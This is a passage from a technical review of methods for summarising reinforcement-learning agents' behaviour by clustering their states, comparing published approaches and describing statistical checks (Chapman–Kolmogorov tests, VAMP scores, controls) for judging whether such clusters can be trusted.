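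In a maze with two walls, two of the first three splits fell exactly along the walls, because learning to get past them was a major change in the agent's behaviour. Bewley and colleagues also studied an agent that learned to land a spacecraft, acting at random for 250 episodes and then training for another 250. All the boundaries between periods fell in the training half, as they should. Neither experiment tested whether the summaries helped people.

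### Following the agent's most likely paths

The method most similar to diffusion clustering is in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2023), which groups states into "meta-states" based on the agent's movements. The method finds the most likely path from each state to every other under the agent's policy, then uses spectral clustering to group states with likely paths between them.

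In the two-room chain, the most likely path from (A, left) to (A, right) has probability 0.294, and the most likely path to (B, left) has probability 0.014. The method should therefore group the states by room, as diffusion distance does at a long lag.

The two measures generally differ because Luss and colleagues consider only the most likely path. If an agent can reach a state by ten routes, each with probability 0.05, their measure is 0.05, whereas the forecast behind diffusion distance can add up all ten probabilities. Their measure also has no lag, so a route on which every move is certain has a likelihood of one, however long it is.

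The clustering formula has an additional term:

$$\sum_{\Phi}\sum_{s \in \Phi}\big[(s - c_\Phi)^2 - \eta\,C(s,\Phi)\big].$$

The first term is the usual squared distance from a state's coordinates to the centroid of its group Φ. C(s,Φ) counts the most likely paths out of the group that pass through s, and η sets the weight of this count. A state that lies on many of these paths is therefore more likely to join the group.

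The same count identifies **strategic states**, which show where the agent is heading. The method picks states that lie on many paths out of the group, but avoids picking states with likely paths between them. In a grid of four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly and the strategic states were the doors. Luss and colleagues had set the number of groups to four, so the method did not have to work out the number of rooms. Groups based on actions were spread across the rooms, because the agent moves in the same direction in parts of several rooms.

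A diffusion centre would instead show a typical state inside each room. The two are complementary, since the centre illustrates what a situation looks like and the other shows how the agent leaves it.

Computing paths between all pairs of states is impractical in larger games, so the method considers only states within a few moves of a chosen starting point. The limit was six moves in a game about finding a key and opening a door, and eight in a small version of Pacman. These explanations can't show patterns that unfold over hundreds of moves.

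The appendix to *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that counting only a sample of the paths halved the computing time for that step and changed Pacman's position in the main strategic state by less than one square on average. The eigenvector routine is designed for symmetric matrices, which suggests that the groups ignore the direction of travel, much as they would if the chain were averaged with its time-reversed version.

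### Predicting actions and predicting movement

Researchers often judge a summary by its fidelity, the share of the agent's actions that the summary predicts correctly. McCalmone and colleagues measured this over about 2,000 steps in each of five environments. CAPS matched or beat both Topin and Veloso's graphs and those of Zahavy and colleagues in every environment except a simple grid world, where Topin and Veloso's method could nearly memorise the agent's actions.

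*ASAP* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2023) groups states by which features matter to the agent's choice of action. Each group has an attention map that gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1. The method learns these weights so that resetting low-weight features to their values at the start of the episode has little effect on the agent's action probabilities. A person sees each group's map and an example state, along with a graph of the moves between groups.

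To test the groups, Bekkemoen and Langseth assigned one action to each and used these actions in place of the agent's own choices. They compared ASAP with k-means clusters of several other quantities. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes, where higher is better.

| What chooses the actions | Mountain Car | Cart Pole | Acrobot | Flappy Bird | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | −114 | 500 | −73 | 480 | 306 |
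| ASAP groups | −133 | 500 | −96 | 458 | 338 |
| Clusters of hidden activity | −114 | 201 | −89 | 2.1 | 310 |
| Clusters of raw states | −200 | 44 | −500 | 2.1 | 51 |

The clusters of hidden activity came from the layer just before the output, as in the Demon Attack recording. They were enough to play three of the games well, but failed completely in Flappy Bird, where the timing of each flap is crucial. ASAP had an advantage because it is trained to preserve the agent's action probabilities. Bekkemoen and Langseth also chose the number of groups partly by inspecting ASAP's results.

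Diffusion clusters could do badly on both kinds of test and still describe the agent's movements well. In the earlier example with two buttons, the agent presses the left button on the left side of either room and the right button on the right side. Topin and Veloso's method would separate the states by which button the agent presses and then stop, because every state has the same value.

| Groups | Predicts the current button | Predicts the room ten steps later |
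|---|---|---|
| Left and right sides | 100% | 50% |
| Room A and room B | 50% | 83% |

A fidelity test would strongly favour the first grouping. Someone who wants to know where the agent will be later needs the second.

### Do the summaries help people?

McCalmone and colleagues tested their graphs on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw one frame from Mountain Car, in which a car has to roll back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out, and had to predict a trained agent's next action. Some also saw a graph of the agent's behaviour and had to find the group in it that matched the frame.

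| Graph shown | Workers | Correct group | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The abstract gives success rates of 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but these cover only the 20 workers in each condition who took longest. The rates for all workers are 70% and 16%, which is still a large difference.

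It is unclear how much of this difference comes from better groups. Only the CAPS graph had descriptions in words, although Topin and Veloso's method can list the features that define each group. It is hard to match a picture of a car to a node with no description, whatever states the node contains. The workers also learned the correct group before they predicted the action, so the second question mostly tested whether they could read the graph.

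Workers without a graph were right only 3% of the time, while guessing among the car's three actions would be right about a third of the time. This suggests that the researchers chose moments where intuition is misleading. That is a reasonable way to test an explanation, but the graph may help less at ordinary moments.

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, let university students ask what would happen if the agent acted differently. The tool gave the expected number of steps to the goal and the probability of failure. Of 44 students who studied Mountain Car, 21 became more confident that they understood the agent, eight became less confident and 15 did not change. In a simpler grid world, 15 of 51 became more confident and ten became less confident. These counts don't match the abstract, which reports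 an increase for 68.2% of users. The study also had no control group, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from the tool's answers.

Luss and colleagues asked more broadly whether people could recognise an agent's goal. They trained one Pacman agent to eat food and another to hunt the ghost. Participants with technical backgrounds saw ten explanations from the researchers' own method and ten from a method based on VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate an agent's actions. For each explanation, participants chose which agent it described or answered that it was unclear.

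The researchers had 32 responses after removing five probable duplicates. Participants identified the agent more accurately with strategic states, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). They marked fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% of the VIPER explanations.

This study is the most relevant to diffusion clusters because it compares a method that groups states by movement with one that groups them by action. But the explanations also looked different, since strategic states appeared as complete game boards while the VIPER version showed rules and maps of possible positions. People might have found complete boards easier to understand however the researchers had grouped the states.

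None of these studies included clusters based on diffusion distance, and Sun and colleagues did not test their clusters with people. The case for diffusion clusters as explanations therefore rests on their mathematical properties and on indirect evidence from similar methods.

| Method | What it needs | What puts states together | What a person sees | Evidence of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
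| Diffusion clusters | Recorded states in order | Similar future states | Example states and a small Markov chain | Paired frames and plots in Demon Attack |
| SAMDP (Zahavy and colleagues) | Hidden activity and values | Similar activity and value, nearby in time | Average images and a graph | Warning test in three games; comparison graph in the CAPS study |
| Abstract policy graph (Topin and Veloso) | Policy, values, transitions and yes-or-no features | Same action, similar value | Feature rules and a graph | Prediction tests; comparison graph in the CAPS study |
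| CAPS (McCalmone and colleagues) | States, actions, values and user statements | Similar features, action and value | Labelled graph | Fidelity test and two user studies |
| Contrastive abstraction (Bewley and colleagues) | Transitions from several policies or stages of training | No split between them that helps tell the policies apart | Boxes, periods and graphs | Two demonstrations |
| Strategic states (Luss and colleagues) | Policy and simulator | Likely paths between them | Example states and intermediate goals | User study with 32 responses |
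| ASAP (Bekkemoen and Langseth) | Named features and action probabilities | Same features matter | Attention maps and a graph | Replacement of the agent by its groups |

### Putting names to diffusion clusters

Splits on named features are easy to read, but they can fail to match how the agent moves between states. A rule such as "oxygen below 20%" might divide a region where the agent moves freely, or join two regions that it rarely moves between. Bewley and colleagues note that groups with more flexible shapes than boxes are possible but may be harder to interpret.

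Diffusion clusters can have any shape, but the method does not describe them. In the Demon Attack recording, a boundary between clusters would be a condition on 512 unnamed numbers. A decision tree trained on those numbers would not help, because a reader could not interpret a rule such as "unit 211 is above 0.4".

One way to combine the two approaches is to form the clusters from the agent's movements and then describe them with named features:

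1. Cluster the recorded states by diffusion distance.
2. Record facts about each moment that a person would understand, such as the position of the cannon and the number of demons.
3. Train a small decision tree to predict the cluster from these facts.
4. Check its predictions on games that played no part in the training.

None of the studies above tested this combination, but the agent that fetches a ball shows what it could reveal. A tree given only the agent's position can't distinguish the outward journey from the return where the routes overlap. Adding whether the agent has the ball lets the tree separate them with one split. Poor predictions can therefore indicate that the tree's inputs lack an important feature, but they could also mean that the clusters reflect noise, or a distinction inside the network that has no simple name.

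The tree's accuracy needs a baseline. If the agent spends 80% of its time in one cluster, a tree with no splits is already right 80% of the time.

Even when the tree is accurate, it is safer to compute the transition probabilities from the original clusters and use the tree only to describe those clusters. If a tree identifies the room correctly 95% of the time in the two-room chain, and its mistakes are independent from one step to the next, each mistake looks like a brief visit to the other room. The average visit then appears to last nine steps instead of 50.

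The labelling step of CAPS would be even simpler to add, because it works on groups however they were formed. One could ask a user for statements about the game and label each diffusion cluster with the ones that are usually true in it. But a statement that is true almost everywhere would appear in every label. A decision tree favours features that distinguish clusters, so it is better suited to explaining why two moments belong to different ones.

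## How can one tell whether the clusters are trustworthy?

K-means returns clusters for any data, even data with no cluster structure. If points lie evenly along a line and we ask for five clusters, it cuts the line into five equal segments. These account for 96% of the variance, although their boundaries are meaningless. Sensible names for the clusters are also weak evidence, because people can usually find something that a few game screens have in common. Researchers who build Markov models of molecules have dealt with this problem for two decades, and most of their checks also work on a recording of an agent.

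### Do the time scales level off?

The check that takes the least computation uses only the sequence of cluster labels. We estimate the coarse-grained chain at several lags and convert its eigenvalues to implied time scales, each of which is the number of steps a pattern takes to fade to 37% of its strength. If the sequence of clusters is a Markov chain, these time scales should not depend on the lag.

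For the earlier rooms joined by a doorway, where the true time scale is 49.5 steps, the two k-means clusters give these estimates:

| Lag | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied time scale | 34.8 | 41.0 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 49.1 |

The estimate climbs quickly and then flattens, so a lag of about ten is a reasonable choice. The curve has this shape because, for a reversible process, grouping states always makes slow patterns appear faster than they are, and the error shrinks as the lag grows (Prinz et al., 2011).

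They also warn that a flat curve does not prove that the clusters form a Markov chain, because the eigenvectors could still change with the lag. Gregory Bowman takes a similar view in *LiveCoMS Roundtable* (Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a collection of separate opinions from researchers. His laboratory uses the curve mostly to discard very bad models.

The Demon Attack games last 369 steps on average, so we can't use them to check whether a time scale of several hundred steps levels off.

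### The Chapman–Kolmogorov test

A stricter check compares the small chain's predictions with what happened later. If the chain at lag τ is right, applying it k times should give the same probabilities as counting transitions directly at lag kτ:

$$\big(\tilde P_\tau\big)^k \approx \tilde P_{k\tau}.$$

This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov test. It fails if a cluster hides something about the past that affects the future. Suppose an agent walks from its starting point through a hallway to a ball, then carries the ball back through the hallway, with one step for each move. If we use three clusters (start, hallway and ball), half of the moves out of the hallway lead to the ball and half lead to the start. In that order, the one-step matrix, its square and the observed two-step matrix are

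$$\tilde P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \tilde P_1^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \tilde P_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An agent at the start is always at the ball two steps later, but the small chain gives it an even chance of being back at the start. This is because the hallway cluster combines states in which the agent is carrying the ball with states in which it is not. Splitting the cluster into those two groups fixes the model.

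Most failures are less obvious. With the two clusters from the doorway example, the small chain at a lag of one predicts that an agent in room B has a 0.961 probability of being there two steps later, close to the true value of 0.966. After 50 steps, the predicted probability is 0.46, compared with a true value of 0.55. Because small errors can grow in this way, Prinz et al. advise against comparing only one lag with twice that lag. Comparisons at very long times don't help either, because both sides of the equation approach the stationary distribution even if the clusters are bad.

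The comparison also needs error bars. For an observed probability p and N counted transitions from the cluster, Prinz et al. use a standard error of √(kp(1 − p)/N). With 1,000 transitions from room B, the standard error at 50 steps is 0.11, so the model would pass despite being wrong by 0.09. With 10,000 transitions, the standard error is 0.035 and the model fails. A model may therefore pass on a short recording only because there was too little data to detect the problem.

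A model that predicts poorly can be improved by using a longer lag or by adding clusters near the boundaries. Prinz et al. simulated a particle in a landscape with two wells for a million steps. With two clusters, the predictions were poor at a lag of 100 steps and good at 500. With six clusters, most of them near the ridge between the wells, the predictions were within the error bars at a lag of 100. Bowman's laboratory therefore keeps thousands of small states for calculations and merges them only for people to look at.

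### Passing is not proof

*Coupled and Hidden Degrees of Freedom in Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2020) points out that a process that violates the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation cannot be Markov, but that satisfying the equation does not prove that a process is Markov. Canturk and Breuer (2024), in *On positively divisible non-Markovian processes*, recount that William Feller did not believe this when a colleague told him, and then constructed a non-Markov process that satisfies the equation himself.

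A simple sequence of heads and tails can satisfy the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation without being Markov. The sequence is made of independent groups of three. The first two entries in each group are fair coin tosses, and the third is heads if they match and tails if they don't. Any two entries in the sequence are independent, so every transition probability is 1/2 at every lag and the equation holds exactly. But someone who looks at the last two entries can predict the next one correctly two thirds of the time, even without knowing where each group begins.

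We can test the clusters by checking whether the previous cluster improves predictions of the next one when the present one is already known. Harrasse and colleagues did this for the regimes they found in language models. In most runs of the reasoning versions, a predictor that used only the present regime scored better than one that also used the previous regime. However, their criterion penalises extra parameters, and with five regimes the second predictor has 100 parameters instead of 20, so the test could miss a weak dependence on the previous regime.

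Their Chapman–Kolmogorov test is harder to interpret. They divided the error by the size of the observed two-step matrix and compared the result with that of shuffled sequences. A shuffled sequence has no memory, so it also satisfies the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation, apart from sampling noise. The division also favours persistent regimes. With five equally common regimes, the two-step matrix has a size of about 2.2 if the model almost never switches regimes and 1 after shuffling, so the same absolute error gives a relative error less than half as large. Sequences simulated from the fitted chain would be a fairer comparison.

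### Scoring models on new data

Several models may pass these tests, so we need a way to choose between them. Wu and Noé (2017), in *Variational approach for learning Markov processes from time series data*, introduced a family of scores for this purpose, called VAMP (variational approach for Markov processes). The VAMP-r score adds up powers of the k largest singular values of the normalised transition table:

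$$\text{VAMP-}r = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^{\,r}.$$

A higher score means the model's summary of the present is more closely related to the future. In the two-room chain, with a lag of one and r = 2, grouping by room scores 1.92 and grouping by position scores 1.16, the same as the staying sums given earlier. The score does not require a reversible chain, so it is suitable for agents.

We must compute the score on data that we didn't use to build the model, because a flexible model can fit noise. Wu and Noé demonstrated this with ten simulated trajectories of 500 steps and a varying number of features. The score on the training data kept rising as they added features, but the score on held-out data peaked at 33 features. With 250 features, the estimated singular value was larger than the true one. For an agent, we should hold out whole games rather than individual steps, since neighbouring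 steps in a game are nearly identical.

*Variational Selection of Features for Molecular Kinetics* (2018) uses held-out scores to compare sets of input features, and one could compare a network's hidden layers the same way. But one can't use the scores to choose the lag. Grouping the two-room chain's states by room gives a score of 1.92 at a lag of one and only 1.44 at a lag of ten, although the rooms are much clearer clusters at the longer lag. *MSM lag time cannot be used for variational model selection* (2017) therefore recommends fixing the lag and the number of time scales before comparing anything else.

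Wu and Noé also give a version, VAMP-E, that can compare models with different numbers of components. A component with a singular value of s in the training data and a correlation of c in the held-out data adds 2sc − s² to the score, provided that its features keep the same scale. If s is 0.9, the component adds 0.72 when c is 0.85 but subtracts 0.09 when c is only 0.4, so a pattern that doesn't recur in the held-out data lowers the score.

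Such patterns are common in practice. In the roundtable, Vincent Voelz describes sets of many short protein simulations in which only one molecule unfolds. VAMP treats this event as an important slow motion, and someone has to remove it by hand. One game in which the agent gets stuck in a corner could have the same effect, so it is worth checking how many games contribute to each slow pattern.

### Repeating the analysis with other settings

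Trustworthy clusters should survive reasonable changes to the lag, the number of clusters, the features and the random seed. Lee and Wasserman note that the kernel width and the number of dimensions often interact in complicated ways, so changing one setting at a time may not be enough.

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so one can compare two clusterings by counting the pairs of states that both group together or both separate. However, two unrelated divisions into ten equal clusters agree on 82% of pairs by chance. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical clusters.

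Prinz et al. found that the two slowest time scales of a small peptide stayed at about 25 and 10 nanoseconds at long lags, across three ways of choosing cluster centres and between 10 and 1,000 clusters. Their simulation lasted a hundred times as long as the slower of these time scales, a ratio that few recordings of agents could match.

Other results depend more on the settings. *A Hydrophobic Cluster Modulates Long-Range Allostery in the TRMT2A RNA Recognition Motif*, a protein study, tried models with four to eight metastable states and chose the one with six. The others failed the Chapman–Kolmogorov test or were too coarse. It is sensible to use the test to choose a model, but passing it is then weaker evidence than passing on fresh data.

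We can compare separately trained copies of an agent by showing them the same recorded screens and checking whether they group the screens the same way. We can't match the networks unit by unit, because unit 211 in one has no particular relation to unit 211 in another. If the groupings differ, the clusters may still be correct for each agent, but each set describes only its own training run, not the game or the training method.

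Agreement between different methods is also evidence that the clusters are trustworthy. If diffusion clusters have the same boundaries as the segments from Gentile and colleagues' change-point method, those boundaries are less likely to come from an error specific to one method.

### What would produce the same clusters?

Stable clusters can still come from something uninteresting, such as a clock on the screen. Four controls help to rule this out:

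- Shuffle the time steps and repeat the whole analysis. Any apparent persistence that remains comes from the method or from how common each cluster is.
- Divide each game into stretches by elapsed time alone. The agent's clusters should predict the future better than these stretches do.
- Cluster the raw states, such as the screen images. If the result is the same, the network's activity has added nothing.
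- Pass the recorded screens through an untrained network of the same design. If its clusters match, they don't depend on what the agent's network learned.

In the last control, the untrained network should process the trained agent's games instead of playing its own. Otherwise both the behaviour and the network change, and we can't tell which caused the difference.

Plots made with t-SNE, like those of the Demon Attack recording, can't replace these controls. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that data with almost no separation between clusters can produce exactly the same plot as strongly clustered data, because adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, so that points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster.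 Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 109, which gives the same plot even though points in different clusters are now only 4% further apart.

Tiny changes can also produce very different plots, as Bergam and colleagues showed by taking 200 points that were all equally far apart and altering the distances by no more than about 1%. In other examples, distant outliers ended up inside ordinary clusters, a serious drawback for anyone looking for unusual behaviour.

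Earlier work has shown that t-SNE displays round, well-separated clusters when they exist, so a plot can help locate possible clusters. But t-SNE uses only the distances between points, not their order in time, so it can't show whether the agent stays in a cluster.

### How rare failures disappear

K-means gives little weight to states that the agent seldom visits. Suppose a dangerous state accounts for 0.001 of visits and has a squared distance of 4 from its cluster's centroid. It adds 0.001 × 4 = 0.004 to the distortion. A common cluster with half of the visits and a mean squared spread of 0.1 adds 0.05. If an extra cluster could halve that spread, it would reduce the distortion by 0.025, about six times as much as giving the dangerous state its own cluster. K-means therefore splits the common cluster and leaves the dangerous state grouped with ordinary ones.

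The risk depends on how the distance treats rare states. In a finite chain, the unweighted squared distance of Sun and colleagues is at most 2, so a state with a frequency of 0.001 adds at most 0.002, however distinctive its future is.

The 1/π weight can help k-means find a rare trap in which the agent gets stuck, but k-means may still miss a brief mistake that ends the game. In a reversible chain, a state's squared distance from the centre of the diffusion map is p₂ₜ(x|x)/π(x) − 1, where p₂ₜ(x|x) is the probability that an agent starting in x is there again after twice the lag. Suppose the dangerous state has π(x) = 0.001. If this probability is 90%, the squared distance is about 900, and k-means will almost certainly separate the state. If it is 0.5%, the squared distance is only 4.

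One remedy is to give known failures more weight when forming the clusters. Multiplying the weight of the dangerous state by 50 raises its contribution from 0.004 to 0.2. We should still use the original weights to compute the coarse-grained chain, or failures will appear far more common than they are.

If we don't know what the failures look like, we can choose centres by distance instead of frequency. Bowman's laboratory uses k-centers, which spreads the centres so that all clusters have roughly the same radius. Because this favours outliers, a few further rounds then move each centre to the most crowded part of its cluster. Some of the small clusters may still be noise, so a person has to inspect them. It also helps to look at the states furthest from each centroid, since typical examples don't show the unusual states in a cluster.

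No clustering method can find a failure that the recording doesn't contain. If a failure never occurs in 130 independent games, its true rate could still be as high as 2.3% per game, at 95% confidence. With a simulator, we can start extra games close to danger, but then the recording contains too many such states. In the roundtable, Daniel Zuckerman explains that the estimated transition probabilities depend on where the data lie within each cluster. The RiteWeight method corrects for this by repeatedly forming new random clusters and adjusting the weights of the trajectory segments. It recovered the correct long-run distribution of a small protein from biased data.

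### When the agent or the game changes

A coarse-grained chain describes one policy in one environment. Further training or a new enemy in the game may change the transition probabilities even if the old clusters still look reasonable. K-means does not detect such changes because it assigns every new state to the nearest centroid, however far away that is.

We can set a warning threshold at the distance that 99% of states in held-out games stay within. If 8% of states in new games lie beyond it, the agent is probably meeting situations that the clusters don't cover. We should also compare the transition probabilities, since an agent can visit familiar states in a new order.

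Further training can also change what the network's units respond to, so the old centroids of hidden-activity clusters may no longer match the same situations. Repeating the analysis from the beginning is safest. A change of environment alone doesn't change what the units respond to. Harrasse and colleagues trained their compressing network on one set of mathematics problems, applied it to two other sets of questions, and found similar regimes in the same language model.

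### Does the label predict anything else?

Clusters can pass all these tests and still be uninteresting. A useful cluster label should predict something we didn't use to form the clusters, such as whether the agent loses a life in the next hundred steps. We can check this by fitting a predictor on some games and testing it on others.

Suppose the agent loses a life within a hundred steps 10% of the time overall, but 30% of the time from one cluster. The cluster label is then informative, but we might be able to identify the same moments from the network's own estimate of future reward, called the value estimate. To find out, we can predict the loss of a life from the value estimate, the current action and the elapsed time, and see whether adding the label improves the prediction.

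### Does the agent use the distinction?

Even perfect prediction doesn't show that a cluster plays a part in the agent's decisions. In the earlier example of a building with two buttons, the rooms are excellent metastable clusters and help predict where the agent will be later, but the agent's choice of button depends only on which side of a room it is on. If we altered its internal record of which room it is in, it would still press the same buttons.

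We can test the two claims with different experiments. To check that a cluster exists in the dynamics, we can load a saved game, move the agent or an enemy so that the state belongs to another cluster, and let the agent play on. The transitions that follow should match the new cluster's row in the coarse-grained chain's transition matrix.

To find out whether the network uses the distinction between clusters A and B, we have to change its activity while keeping the screen the same. If we replace the part of the activity that separates A from B, an agent in A should act as it normally does in B. We also need to try random changes of the same size, and changes that move the activity within A. If these alter the agent's actions just as much, the boundary between the clusters has no special role.

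The choice of which layer to change also matters. The Demon Attack network computes its reward estimates directly from the last hidden layer, so almost any large change there can alter the action. A different action would therefore be weak evidence that the network relies on the clusters. Changing an earlier layer would be more informative, because later layers still have to process the result.

The network computes its activity from the last few frames at each decision and has no other memory. A single change to that activity therefore affects one action, after which the network responds to whatever is on the screen. If its activity stays in one cluster for a long time, that is because the game keeps presenting similar screens, partly as a result of the agent's own actions. We should therefore attribute a persistent cluster to the interaction between the agent and the game, rather than to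 a plan or mood held in the network's memory. A recurrent network, which passes information from one step to the next, could have persistent internal states, and a single change to its activity might then have lasting effects.

Finally, an intervention on a slow pattern may not affect the event we care about. In the roundtable, Edina Rosta and Ahmed Fadhluddin describe a simulated landscape with nine wells, which they altered to make its slowest pattern fade as fast as possible. The system as a whole settled 1,308 times faster, but the journey between two chosen wells became slightly slower. When they altered the landscape to speed up that journey instead, it became 947 times faster. Similarly, someone who wants to prevent a particular failure should measure how often the agent reaches it before and after the intervention, instead of relying on a change in the slowest pattern.
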